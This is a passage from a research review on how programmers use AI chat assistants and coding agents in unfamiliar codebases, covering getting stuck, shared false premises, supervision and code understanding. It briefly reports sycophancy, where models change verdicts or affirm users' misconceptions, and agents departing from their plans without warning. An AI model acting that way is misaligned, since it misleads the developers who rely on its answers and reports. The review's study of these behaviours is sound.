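There is some evidence that reflection is also rare in students' conversations with AI. In *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025), most exchanges between students and an AI assistant stayed in one phase, usually monitoring the work in progress, rather than moving through planning, monitoring and evaluation. However, the conversations would not show whether students evaluated solutions on their own. The study proposes an assistant that asks whether a solution would work for a new task, or suggests checking unusual cases. In the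 registration example, it might ask what happens when someone registers the same email address twice.

Anderson and colleagues recommend that developers spend more time planning and looking back, mainly because some participants stayed stuck for longer when they kept pursuing the same idea without questioning it. Their counts of who reflected do not show that reflecting helped. Three unassisted participants reflected, but only one unassisted participant finished, so at least two of those who reflected did not finish. Among ChatGPT users, three finished and only one reflected, so at least two finished without any reflection that the analysts noticed.

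## Getting stuck and getting unstuck

Nine of the ten participants in the registration study got stuck at least once. Anderson and colleagues noticed these moments while labelling the recordings, and two researchers then went back through the sessions together to look for more. They sorted the moments into seven types, grouped the types under Polya's phases, and noted how participants got unstuck.

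| Polya phase | Type of stuck moment | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Too little understanding to make a plan | P1 | P3 | P1 learned more; P3 handed the coding to ChatGPT |
| Understanding | Flawed understanding | | P3, P10, P11 | ChatGPT corrected P10; P3 and P11 found none |
| Planning | Flawed plan | | P10 | Asking for advice |
| Planning | Knowing what to do but not how | P6 | P7 | P6 skipped ahead; P7 tried an alternative |
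| Acting | Good plan, defective code | | P2 | ChatGPT diagnosed the error |
| Looking back | Failure to look back | P5 | | Revisiting the code or approach, which P5 did not do |
| Looking back | Puzzled by the result | | P2 | Rerunning the application and rereading the code |

An empty cell means only that Anderson and colleagues describe no such case. They took most of their examples from ChatGPT users, do not say how often each type occurred, and do not claim the list is complete. The types also overlap. P5 appears under looking back because they never questioned their understanding of the application, but that understanding was wrong, so the case would also fit under flawed understanding.

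### What ChatGPT could and could not unblock

P1, who worked without ChatGPT, started with createUser, the function that stores a new user in the database. After briefly checking the database setup file, P1 spent fifteen minutes looking for examples of createUser and searched the web for phrases such as "js createUser". Any programmer can give a function that name, so most pages that mention it describe other applications. Forty minutes into the session, P1 stopped searching for the name and asked what information the function should accept. They quickly found an online example of how to insert a row into a database.

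P6, also unassisted, had found the right line to change but had "forgotten how to insert a user". After half an hour of web searches, P6 still did not know the syntax of the insert statement and moved on to the next subtask.

ChatGPT would probably have resolved both problems within minutes, because the syntax of an insert statement is the same in every project that uses the same database tools, and public code has many examples. P3, who understood the application as little as P1 did, got past this kind of problem by having ChatGPT write the code.

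P7 had ChatGPT and got stuck in the same way as P6, knowing what to do but not how. P7 wanted to attach a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so that the programmer can inspect it, and asked ChatGPT "how to run it in debug mode". ChatGPT gave generic instructions. P7 described the setup in more detail but still spent half an hour on problems with the environment, then gave up on the debugger and added lines that print what the program is doing. The answer P7 needed depended on how the project ran on P7's computer, which ChatGPT had no access to.

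P2's case falls between these two. The registration form produced a "UNIQUE constraint" error for users.email. ChatGPT explained that the database already contained a user with that email address. P2 did not believe it, added print lines to check, found that ChatGPT was right and fixed the code. ChatGPT needed only general knowledge of databases and one fact about this application, which was in the error message.

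These few cases suggest that an assistant mostly helps when programmers are stuck because they lack general knowledge. Anderson and colleagues report that web searches also sometimes helped and sometimes hindered, so ChatGPT was not the only source of bad leads.

### How P11 lost an hour and P10 did not

P11's longest impasse began with a small mistake by ChatGPT.

1. P11 had to connect two functions and could not see how. They started adding print lines to follow the flow of the application, then gave up and handed the job to ChatGPT with a pasted snippet.
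2. ChatGPT identified the snippet as a "service-level or database-layer function" and recommended calling it directly. That is sensible advice for such a function, which other back-end code can simply call. But this was a controller, which handles requests that reach the server. Front-end code should send a request to the right route instead of calling the controller itself.
3. P11 made the change, considered the subtask complete and moved on.
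4. During testing, an error appeared because the front end was calling the controller directly.
5. P11 asked ChatGPT about the problem in several ways. They pasted a snippet, asked whether it contained an error, and supplied the error message. ChatGPT answered each question as P11 had put it, and none of the answers corrected the original label.

P11 spent the next hour on this error and did not finish the task. The advice followed logically from the label, so to find the mistake P11 needed to check the label itself, by finding out where in the application the function belonged.

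P10 received bad advice too. They planned with ChatGPT how to add the new user to the database and were satisfied with its reasons for the suggested code. When P10 wrote the code, the editor highlighted part of it as an error. The plan was wrong, and P10 had not noticed this from ChatGPT's detailed rationale. P10 asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong and got a differently structured solution that avoided the problem.

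On another change, P10 misread ChatGPT's correct advice, edited the wrong function and got an error message. When P10 asked for help, ChatGPT kept to its original advice, at one point beginning a reply with "Then this is 100% because". After more exchanges, P10 understood the advice and edited the correct function.

Persistence helped here only because the advice was correct. An assistant can sound just as certain when it is wrong, so P10 could not have relied on its tone. The editor marked P10's faulty code before they had built much on top of it, while P11 didn't discover their mistake until they tested the feature, when other recent changes could also have caused the problem.

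### When the prompt carries the mistake

P3 had a mistaken idea of how the registration page interacted with the other files and included it in prompts asking for help with errors. ChatGPT based its suggestions on the same idea, and they did not work. Anderson and colleagues call this a shared flawed understanding.

Suppose a programmer writes, "The server receives the form but doesn't save the user. Why?" when the form never reaches the server. The assistant is likely to list reasons why a server might fail to save something, such as a faulty insert statement. The programmer tries a fix, reports that it didn't work and asks again. The conversation now contains the false premise, an answer that assumes it and a failed fix, which may lead the assistant to give another answer of the same kind. In P11's case, the false premise came from the assistant's reply, but later prompts repeated it in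 the same way.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe this problem mathematically. Applied to debugging, their model starts with a set of possible explanations, and each exchange rules some out. If the assistant misinterprets one exchange and rules out the true explanation, every later proposal is wrong. A failed proposal shows that something went wrong, but not at which step.

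Their simplest method for finding that step supposes that exactly one assumption is wrong and that all explanations start out equally likely. For each assumption, it counts the explanations that become possible if only that assumption is dropped. If dropping "this is a database function" allows six explanations, dropping "the server is running" allows three, and dropping "the address is correct" allows one, then the first assumption has a 6/10 probability of being wrong.

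Starting a new chat removes a false premise, but it also discards everything useful in the conversation, and the programmer may repeat the premise in the new one. Morosini and colleagues therefore built a system that estimates which assumption is at fault and either deletes it, asks the user to confirm it or leaves it alone. After an initial failure, the system needed 46 to 79 percent fewer additional turns than the best alternative they tested. But they did not test it on debugging conversations, and it needs a list of candidate explanations, which is hard to draw up for unfamiliar code.

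Without help, models recover poorly from early mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), 15 models scored 39 percent lower on average when simulated users revealed a task over several turns instead of all at once. The models often made assumptions early and then relied on them too heavily.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, measured how often models detect a faulty premise in a programming task. They damaged each of 600 short problems in three ways, which gave 1,800 faulty versions. GPT-4o, the default model in the registration study, pointed out the fault in 26 percent of cases, and in 68 percent when the prompt told it to check the premises. Without such a prompt, DeepSeek-R1 did best of the 15 models, at 57 percent.

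P11 could perhaps have gotten unstuck by asking ChatGPT to question the information it had been given, but would first have had to suspect that something was wrong with that information. The comparison with debugging is also loose, because two thirds of the faulty problems were missing information and only the other third contained misleading statements.

Confident phrasing makes matters worse. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) reports that models asked to find signs of poor design in code changed their verdict on the same code in up to 72 percent of cases when the prompt included a misleading opinion.

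A chatbot that agrees with a programmer's mistaken ideas can also make it harder to get unstuck. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices debugged two machine learning programs, each with four planted errors. They used a chatbot that affirmed their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that was more likely to correct them for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and had the same information. With the affirming chatbot, participants corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time relying on unhelpful replies and performed significantly worse. Yet 71 percent said they noticed no difference between the chatbots.

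However, the researchers designed one chatbot to agree, so the experiment shows how agreement affects novices but not how often ordinary assistants behave that way.

An assistant can also mislead programmers when it isn't agreeing with them. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* describes a "hallucination loop", in which a reasonable-looking suggestion sends the programmer in a fruitless direction. On most measures in that experiment, programmers without the assistant did as well as or better than those with it. The exceptions were complete novices with simple bugs and experts, who could save some time. The assistant ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now far out of date.

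### Would an agent that reads the files break the loop?

A coding agent would probably have avoided ChatGPT's mistake with P11's snippet, because it could have opened the file containing the function, found the route that led to it and seen that the function was a controller. P3's problem is harder because the mistake came from the programmer, and an agent might believe the programmer over the code.

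*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this with two collections of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. In both, an agent has to repair a project, and the project's own tests determine whether it succeeded. The researchers had another agent study each problem and its correct solution, then write a plausible but wrong diagnosis, such as a claim that the bug was in a particular file. They added this diagnosis to the task as the user's opinion. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

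| Model | Verified | Verified with wrong diagnosis | Pro | Pro with wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 | 68.8 | 53.8 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 | 70.8 | 53.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 57.5 | 48.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, every model kept between 80 and 91 percent of its original score, so the agents usually coped with the user's false premise. When they did not, they tended to accept it early in the run, mostly without examining it. Some then treated the user's idea as their own hypothesis, which would make it harder for a programmer reading the agent's explanation to notice their own mistake.

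Running the tests helped agents recover. Agents solved 50 to 61 percent of the Verified problems even when the researchers told them always to follow the misleading suggestion. A general warning about misleading suggestions made little difference there. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 11.1 percent with the warning and 10.9 percent without it.

False hints do not always mislead models. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests models on which versions of a software package satisfy a given rule. On 61 hard questions, a tentative wrong hint usually changed no more than two answers, while a tentative correct hint raised one model's accuracy from 67 to 97 percent. The hints began "I think", much like those in *XYEval*, so the difference between the two papers' results may depend less on tone than on how easily a model can check the answer. Checking a version rule takes a few steps, but checking a diagnosis in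 a large project may take many.

P11's mistake also ended up in the code, where an agent would have found it. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng et al., 2026) tested how agents deal with a user's mistaken edits. While an agent worked on a problem, a simulated user made a small change near the fault that conflicted with the correct repair, and told the agent about it. Across nine models, the share of problems solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, but by only 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 for GPT 5.5. In 63.3 percent of failed runs, the user's wrong code was still there at the end.

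GPT 5.5 therefore lost far more from a wrong diagnosis than from wrong code. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different samples of problems and different agent software. The difference may arise because tests expose faulty code directly, whereas a wrong diagnosis influences where the agent looks.

Agents also make false assumptions. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven 2025 models on command-line tasks and looked for the error that decided each failure. The most common cause, at 30.7 percent, was an unverified assumption about the task or the computer. One agent tried to use sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and set up the required folder in the wrong place.

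The decisive error typically came at step 7, and its first visible sign appeared at about step 16. P11 had a similar delay. Once a run was beyond saving, repairing the wrong problem took up 39 percent of the wasted steps, more than any other behaviour. Before that point, 92 percent of successful runs responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37 percent of failed ones. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the largest group of failed runs (35.1 percent of 1,100) got stuck in loops or used up their budget.

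Reading the files therefore removes one source of false premises but leaves others. None of these experiments included a real programmer, who might notice the agent's mistake or might repeat their own in every prompt. To find out whether agents break the loop, researchers could give newcomers a codebase with a trap like P11's controller and randomly assign them to a chat assistant or an agent running the same model. They could also tell half of each group to report only what they observed and the other half to include a diagnosis. They could then measure how many people ended up sharing a false premise with the assistant and how long they took to discover it.

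### Noticing that one is stuck

A programmer who is stuck has to recognise it and then try something else. Psychologists call this awareness and control of one's own thinking metacognition. Anderson and colleagues consider it essential to success and illustrate it with P7 and P5.

P7 gave up on the debugger after half an hour, switched to print statements and finished the task just before time ran out. P5, who did not have ChatGPT, did not realise that the front end and back end were running on different ports. Anderson and colleagues describe P5 as "messing around" in the editor instead of searching or considering other approaches, and P5 did not finish. P5 was not generally reluctant to look things up, since they made 36 web searches, more than any other unassisted participant.

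The comparison is suggestive, but the two participants faced different problems. P7 could see that the debugger would not connect, while P5 had a false belief about the application that nothing on the screen plainly contradicted. P7 also had ChatGPT and five years of industry experience, compared with P5's two. Changing approach did not guarantee success, since P1 and P6 both did and neither finished.

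Earlier studies of novices had linked getting stuck with poor metacognition. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in an introductory course write a short C++ program with Copilot and ChatGPT available. The program had to report whether a user had entered more positive or more negative numbers. Twenty students succeeded within the 35-minute limit, but ten showed at least one metacognitive difficulty.

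One student misread the task and began counting even and odd numbers. Copilot used the student's variable names to generate nearly all the code for this wrong problem. When the program gave wrong answers, the student asked ChatGPT why, and it pointed to variables without starting values, a real flaw but unrelated to the misreading. After rereading the instructions several times, the student exclaimed, "I've been doing this wrong the entire time", and had a correct solution within three minutes. Both tools had worked from the student's false premise, as ChatGPT did with P3.

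An earlier study of 31 students solving the same problem without AI had identified five difficulties, including an unwillingness to abandon a wrong solution that seems nearly finished. Prather and colleagues saw all five again and added three. Copilot's suggestions interrupted students' thinking, the tools misled them, and some students fell behind in the course without realising it. On average, students with difficulties accepted 34.1 percent of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5 percent for the others. Several who had struggled said afterwards that the tools had helped them reason or check their ideas, but the recordings showed them copying solutions.

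All 21 students had the tools, so the study cannot show whether AI made these difficulties more common. Weaker students may have had more difficulties and also accepted more suggestions because they could not judge them.

Later studies of how students ask for help have found similar results. In *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,290 prompts that 71 beginners sent to GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025. Many students used it mainly to fix something that had already gone wrong. Students who asked for help in different ways differed greatly in how many times they submitted their code, but their scores did not differ significantly. Scores had little room to differ because students could resubmit without limit and eventually solved 98 percent of the tasks.

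In *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025), students valued planning hints but asked for debugging hints more often, especially on harder questions. Most asked for only one kind of hint per question, perhaps because they did not always recognise what kind of help they needed. Stronger students asked for more hints overall, so asking for help is not in itself a sign of weakness. *Beyond the Benefits* (2025), a review of research on AI in computing education, cites a study in which students could not tell whether they understood an assistant's responses or were only repeating them.

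Prompts that make people stop and assess their own understanding may help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites meta-analyses of computer-based teaching that found moderate gains in learning from such feedback. Anderson and colleagues suggest that programming tools could detect when developers are stuck, and why. Several questions in a row about the same error, like P11's, would be an obvious signal, but P10 also kept asking about the same change shortly before getting it right. A tool that relied on repetition alone would sometimes interrupt a programmer who was about to succeed.

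## When a coding agent makes the edits

When a programmer hands a change to a coding agent, the agent does much of the work of understanding the problem and most of the work of carrying out the plan, to use Polya's terms. The programmer plans by writing a specification and looks back by reviewing code they did not write.

### Specifying, monitoring and reviewing

Engineers studied people who supervise autopilots and industrial robots long before coding agents existed. In Thomas Sheridan's classic account, the supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) checked how well this account fits coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked the developers to draw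 how they supervise them.

In the developers' diagrams, Sheridan's planning and teaching stages had merged, because an agent can act directly on a plan written in plain language. Developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it, and while waiting they gave instructions to other agents, did other work or watched YouTube. They treated review as a separate stage, after which they either sent the agent a correction or fixed the code by hand. In Sheridan's last stage, supervisors improve their own understanding. This stage was optional in the diagrams, and developers used it to write lessons into files that the agent would read next time.

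None of the stages is for learning the code. These developers brought tasks from their own projects, so they needed such a stage less. A newcomer would have to learn the code either by asking the agent about it while planning or while reviewing.

Park and colleagues also analysed discussions on Reddit from May to August 2026. In a sample of 30 threads they marked 1,114 passages about supervising agents, of which 366 concerned review, 73 monitoring and 40 fixing code by hand. These counts show what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time.

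Interviews suggest that developers rarely monitored coding agents in 2025. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) talked to 17 regular users of coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company, in July and August 2025. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because developers had divided their work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly.

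These developers relied on review instead, and reviewed more strictly when the agent was changing an existing codebase. One read and approved every line, because colleagues in meetings would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. But reviewing was tiring, and after each correction developers felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. Some took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee of correct code or assuming that the agent had followed its plan. The second shortcut is especially risky for someone who does not know the code, because an agent can depart from its plan without warning.

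### Ten developers and a golf application

The closest look at agents in unfamiliar code is *Beyond the Prompt*, a laboratory study of ten people that Yunhan Qiao, Summit Haque and Christopher Hundhausen published in September 2026. All three had worked on the 2025 Copilot experiment with undergraduates. The eye-tracking study of novices has the same main title but is a different paper.

In March 2026, each participant spent up to two and a quarter hours using GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to work on an application for tracking golf rounds and competitions. The application had about 67,000 lines of code in 363 files, and no participant had seen it before. They all used AI assistants every day and had at least three years of professional experience with the application's JavaScript tools.

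Participants had to build a form with several tabs for creating a tournament. The back end already worked and was documented, so they only needed to write the front end and connect it. The researchers divided the job into six tasks with 136 automated tests. Participants could run the tests at any time but not read them, and had to pass every test for one task before starting the next.

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen collected three kinds of evidence:

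- **What participants asked.** Three language models labelled 380 prompts, and a label counted if at least two of them agreed. Among other things, the labels recorded whether a prompt asked the agent to check its own work.
- **What participants did.** Two researchers divided the screen recordings into 14 activities, including watching the agent work, reviewing its changes, reading code and running tests.
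- **What participants understood.** After each task, participants explained how they had worked and how their solution worked. The language models graded the first answer from 0 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, comparing the second with the participant's own code. Only the first two tasks counted, for a maximum of 14 points.

The researchers then split the participants at the median for tests passed and again at the median for understanding, which gave four groups they call personas.

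| Persona | People | Tests passed (of 136) | Understanding (of 14) | Time monitoring the agent | Time viewing code | Prompts asking the agent to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful Directors | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | 24.7% | 1.5% | about 17% |
| Hands-off Delegator | 1 (P06) | 112 | 0 | 11.7% | rarely | 29.5% |
| Close Steerer | 1 (P08) | 31 | 10 | 38.0% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| Detail Specifiers | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 11.3% | 7.7% | 20.0% |

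Figures for the groups of four are averages, and the 17 percent follows from averages that the researchers give for larger groups.

The ten participants spent about 19 percent of their time monitoring the agent, or 26 minutes of a full session. Those with high understanding scores averaged 27 percent, and those with low scores averaged 11 percent. One high scorer, P10, monitored for 39.6 percent of the time, but the gap remains wide without P10 (24 percent against 11). Monitoring was much less closely related to passing tests. Participants who passed more tests monitored for 22 percent of the time and the others for 17 percent, and the difference almost disappears without P10.

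Someone who watches an agent sees which files it opens and in what order, which could teach them how the parts of the application work together. But a developer who already understands web applications may find the agent's work easier to follow, and so be more willing to watch it. The recordings also can't show whether someone with the agent's window open was paying attention to it.

### Who does the checking

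Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen found that the two personas that devoted the largest share of their requests to having the agent verify its own work did the least command-line testing themselves. Asking an agent to check its work can therefore replace a programmer's own checking instead of adding to it.

The evidence for this is thin. The two groups of four barely differed in how often they asked for checks (20 percent of prompts against about 17 percent). The wide gap is between two individuals, P06 and P08. P08's percentages fit a total of 31 prompts, so 6.5 percent would be two requests. Someone who has asked an agent to run the tests may also reasonably decide not to run them again, but they lose the chance to notice something the agent did not report.

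P06 asked for checks most often and passed 112 tests, the same number as in the first four tasks. Asked to explain the work, P06 said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." P06 still spent more time writing prompts than participants in the other personas did on average, pasted in error messages, started nine new chats and stopped the agent nine times. About a quarter of P06's prompts asked the agent to inspect or explain something.

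P06's score of 0 means that P06 could not explain the code and did not name a single action taken during either task. Someone who had worked on the tasks for that long must have remembered something, so part of the score may reflect short answers. Still, P06's case is clear evidence that a developer can deliver several working features in an unfamiliar codebase and be unable to say how they work.

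P08, the opposite case, passed 31 tests and so cannot have finished the second task, but explained the unfinished solution well enough to score 10. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen treat P06 and P08 as individual cases, not types of developer.

The other groupings are fragile too. The cutoff between high and low performance put P03, with 67 tests, and P07, with 65, in different personas, although both were partway through the third task. Without P06, the participants with low understanding averaged 8.5 points and those with high understanding 10.6, so most of the developers could explain a good deal of their work.

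The study had no unassisted group, so it can't show how much these developers would have understood after doing the work themselves. Such a group would have been hard to find, since METR had trouble recruiting developers who would work without AI. Balepur and colleagues found that students using an agent understood their own code less well than students using a chatbot, but that experiment had no unassisted group either.

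### Reading almost no code

The ten developers spent little time reading code, about 4 percent on average, or five or six minutes of a full session. The share ranged from 0.7 percent for P08 to an average of 7.7 percent for the Detail Specifiers, and one person accounted for most of that group's reading time. In the 2025 experiment by Shihab and colleagues, undergraduates spent 26.6 percent of their time viewing code when working without Copilot and 22.0 percent with it.

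The two studies differ in almost every respect, so comparing their figures doesn't establish that chat assistants reduced reading slightly and agents nearly eliminated it. The undergraduates had 30 minutes for each feature, and their instructions named the files to edit. The professionals had over two hours, a codebase more than 17 times as large, and years of experience with the tools it used. Experienced developers may need to read less to follow what is happening.

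The two studies also labeled reading differently. In the undergraduate study, reading newly inserted code in the editor counted as viewing code. In the newer study, reading the agent's changes before accepting them counted as reviewing output, and reading a preview of an edit counted as viewing a response. Some of the missing reading was therefore probably recorded under other categories. The researchers also warn that people can read without touching the mouse or keyboard, so the recordings may understate reading.

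Even so, the difference is large, and the reading that remained was different. A developer who reads only the agent's changes sees the changed lines and a few around them, and misses the nearby code that a search would have turned up. A fair test would have similar developers work in the same codebase, some with an agent and some without, and use eye tracking to measure all the code they read.

### What developers type

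Everyday programming often lacks the written requirements that come with laboratory tasks. *Programming by Chat*, from April 2026, analyses 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 11,579 sessions between September 2024 and March 2026. The developers used a tool that saved their chats into their public projects. Both assistants could by then edit several files and run commands. The researchers left out terminal programs such as Claude Code, partly because it was hard to separate what people had typed from the tools' own output.

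The researchers developed 20 labels to describe a message's purpose and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, apply them. A message could have more than one label.

| Purpose of the message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Adjusting or refining existing code | 24.8% |
| Describing a malfunction | 14.8% |
| Pasting an error log | 8.8% |
| Asking about the project or its code | 8.2% |
| Correcting the assistant when it missed the intention | 7.2% |
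| Asking for something new | 5.9% |
| Asking the assistant to review code or inspect results | 4.0% |

Developers rarely specified the whole job at the start. They asked for something, looked at the result and asked for changes. Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones, which could be as short as "Nope, still gray."

About a quarter of messages reported a failure, and developers usually pasted the error or described what they saw without suggesting a cause. One wrote that a table "doesn't update until I refresh". Reporting only the symptom avoids misleading the assistant with a wrong diagnosis. Agents in *XYEval* solved fewer problems when the user supplied one. But developers who never look for the cause miss what they would have learned about the code by searching.

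Questions about the project were about a third as common as reports of failure. Most concerned behaviour, such as how the system works out where to place an icon on a map. Few were about what a particular piece of code does or how it is organised. Developers were learning about their programs much as a user would, from how the programs behaved.

They may still have read the code, since people can open and read a file without sending a message. The projects also differ from the unfamiliar codebases in the laboratory studies. Two thirds had a single contributor, and the typical project had 15 saved versions spread over four active days. Most of these people were probably building something small of their own. But if an assistant wrote most of the code, the developer may have known it little better than someone who had just joined the project.

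The researchers also sorted the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages into six types. The most common were steady refinement (24 percent) and debugging (20 percent). In 16 percent, developers mainly planned or asked about the system. In 9 percent, they set a task and then mostly told the assistant to continue. This resembles what the programmer Andrej Karpathy in 2025 called vibe coding, which means accepting generated code without reading it. The types overlap a great deal, so these shares are approximate.

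### How experienced developers keep control

Professionals say they work differently. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. The 13 worked for 45 minutes on tasks they chose.

All 13 participants restricted their agents in some way. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The typical prompt covered about two steps. Participants named files, libraries and requirements in their prompts, and some wrote standing rules for the agent. Nine developers working within their expertise reviewed every change. Some then told the agent what to revise, and others edited the code themselves because explaining everything again later would take longer.

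Developers kept control differently when the work was unfamiliar. Three let the agent drive the implementation and did not necessarily review its code, but they watched its decisions and tested the program. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra packages, and the third used a debugger to find a fault in generated code. A fourth developer, refactoring a codebase he did not know, had the agent explain the architecture and made the changes himself.

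These few cases matter for newcomers, who lack the knowledge needed to review each change. A developer can use general experience to recognize an unnecessary package or a result that looks wrong, but needs to know the project to notice that it already has a function for the same job. In the survey, 17 respondents considered agents unsuitable for integrating with existing or older code, and only 3 considered them suitable. One respondent complained that agents often wrote new code for things that core libraries already did.

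Huang and colleagues recruited the respondents through AI projects on GitHub, so the respondents were, if anything, inclined to like AI, which makes their complaints more credible. But the paper's title is too strong, because the 13 people who worked in front of researchers and the 99 who described their own habits may be more careful than professionals usually are. The researchers have since noted that better tools may reduce the need to review every line, though they expect that production software will still need human supervision.

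### Work that AI brought within reach

Agents also affect which unfamiliar code people are willing to change. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft in August whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 4,000 developers they invited, 331 gave usable answers.

Forty-five percent of answers described doing familiar work faster. Another 36.9 percent described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and 12.4 percent described new work, such as directing agents and writing instructions for them. The rest named no specific task.

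Several answers concern unfamiliar code. One developer reported that they could work on a new codebase within 30 minutes, when getting to know one used to take days. Another, who had been limited to the back end, could now build a whole feature. Others said they could troubleshoot without bothering their boss or colleagues. Overall, 24.2 percent of answers described work the developer had previously lacked the skills, knowledge or capacity to do.

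Comparing assisted with unassisted work misses part of the effect on people who would never have attempted a change without AI, because they have no unassisted time to compare. They may also understand the code less well than the specialist who would otherwise have made the change, but better than if they had left it alone.

The survey can't show how good this work was. Its question invited positive answers, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had saved them time. Being able to work on a codebase after 30 minutes may also mean being able to direct an agent in it, as P06 did. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers can become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. One respondent worried that developers are more likely to miss something as their own knowledge goes stale.

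### Stronger agents

Newer agents have overtaken the ones in all these studies. Huang and colleagues mostly saw people use Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and the golf study used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen labelled their prompts with newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

This probably changes supervision more than it changes specification. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggested that developers did little monitoring because each task was short. Now that agents can work for much longer, watching them from start to finish is impractical. On Reddit, Park and colleagues found one developer who let agents run "for days without interruption" after careful planning. Others had one model write a plan and another criticise it until the two agreed. A newcomer who works this way may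 see the code only once it is finished, or never.

Stronger agents would also change the results of the golf study. Its tasks were close to ideal for an agent because they came with written requirements, documented connections to the back end and a full set of tests. A current agent could probably pass most of the 136 tests with little steering. That would shrink the gap in tests passed between the Watchful Directors and the Detail Specifiers, and make P06's way of working look even more efficient. But a stronger agent alone would not have made P06 better at explaining the code, because P06 had not looked at the files.

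## What programmers understand after the change

In the golf application study, P06 had an agent build several working features but could not explain any of them. To find out how much AI usually affects understanding, researchers have to test people after they finish. When researchers have asked participants about the existing codebase they were changing, most of which someone else wrote, the differences have been too small to measure. But participants have known less about the code they produced during the session when an assistant wrote more of it.

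### Knowing an existing codebase

After working on each feature in the Copilot experiment by Qiao and colleagues, the 15 graduate students had ten minutes to answer eight questions about the application. The questions included which function they would look at if a form's fields did not reset properly, and how the application would behave without a certain block of code. Students averaged 7.86 out of 15 points after working without Copilot and 7.27 after working with it (p = 0.59). Eight did worse with Copilot and seven did better.

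Ten of the 15 said Copilot had not helped them understand the codebase. One found it easier to write code "without having to think or understand what other parts of the codebase" it affected.

The experiment was so small that it could easily have missed some harm to students' understanding, so a p-value of 0.59 does not show that they understood the application equally well in both conditions. If students who did well on one quiz tended to do fairly well on the other (a correlation of 0.5), the 95 percent confidence interval for Copilot's effect runs from about 2.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher. A loss of 2.3 points would be more than a quarter of what students scored without Copilot. Under the same assumption, an experiment with 15 students would detect a true loss of one point only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 75 students.

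The instructions, like the fixed order of the tasks, make the result harder to interpret. Nobody told the students to try to understand the code as they worked, and the 30-minute limit gave them little reason to. Students who expected to maintain the application might have used Copilot differently.

Qiao and colleagues also checked whether the students who gained most from Copilot had lost understanding. The more tests a student gained with Copilot, the worse they tended to do on questions about the effects of removing code (a correlation of −0.57, p = 0.026). One student passed nine tests and got none of the four points for these questions. But the researchers had looked at five categories of question, so one of them was fairly likely to show a pattern by chance. They corrected for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which raises the p-value to 0.30. It is plausible that students skip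 the reasoning that would let them predict side effects, but this result is weak evidence for it.

### Understanding and success in the registration study

Anderson and colleagues rated each participant's understanding from their answers and from a sketch of the system. A high rating required a good overall picture of the application and accurate detail, such as which function calls which. A medium rating meant a gap in one of these, and a low rating meant gaps in both. P2's sketch, for example, contained all the key parts and their connections, while P3's left out many parts and connected others wrongly.

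| Understanding | Finished without ChatGPT | Finished with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Medium | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Low | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Each group had one person rated high for understanding, three rated medium and one rated low. ChatGPT made no visible difference to how much people understood, but a study with five people per group and a three-level rating could miss a large difference.

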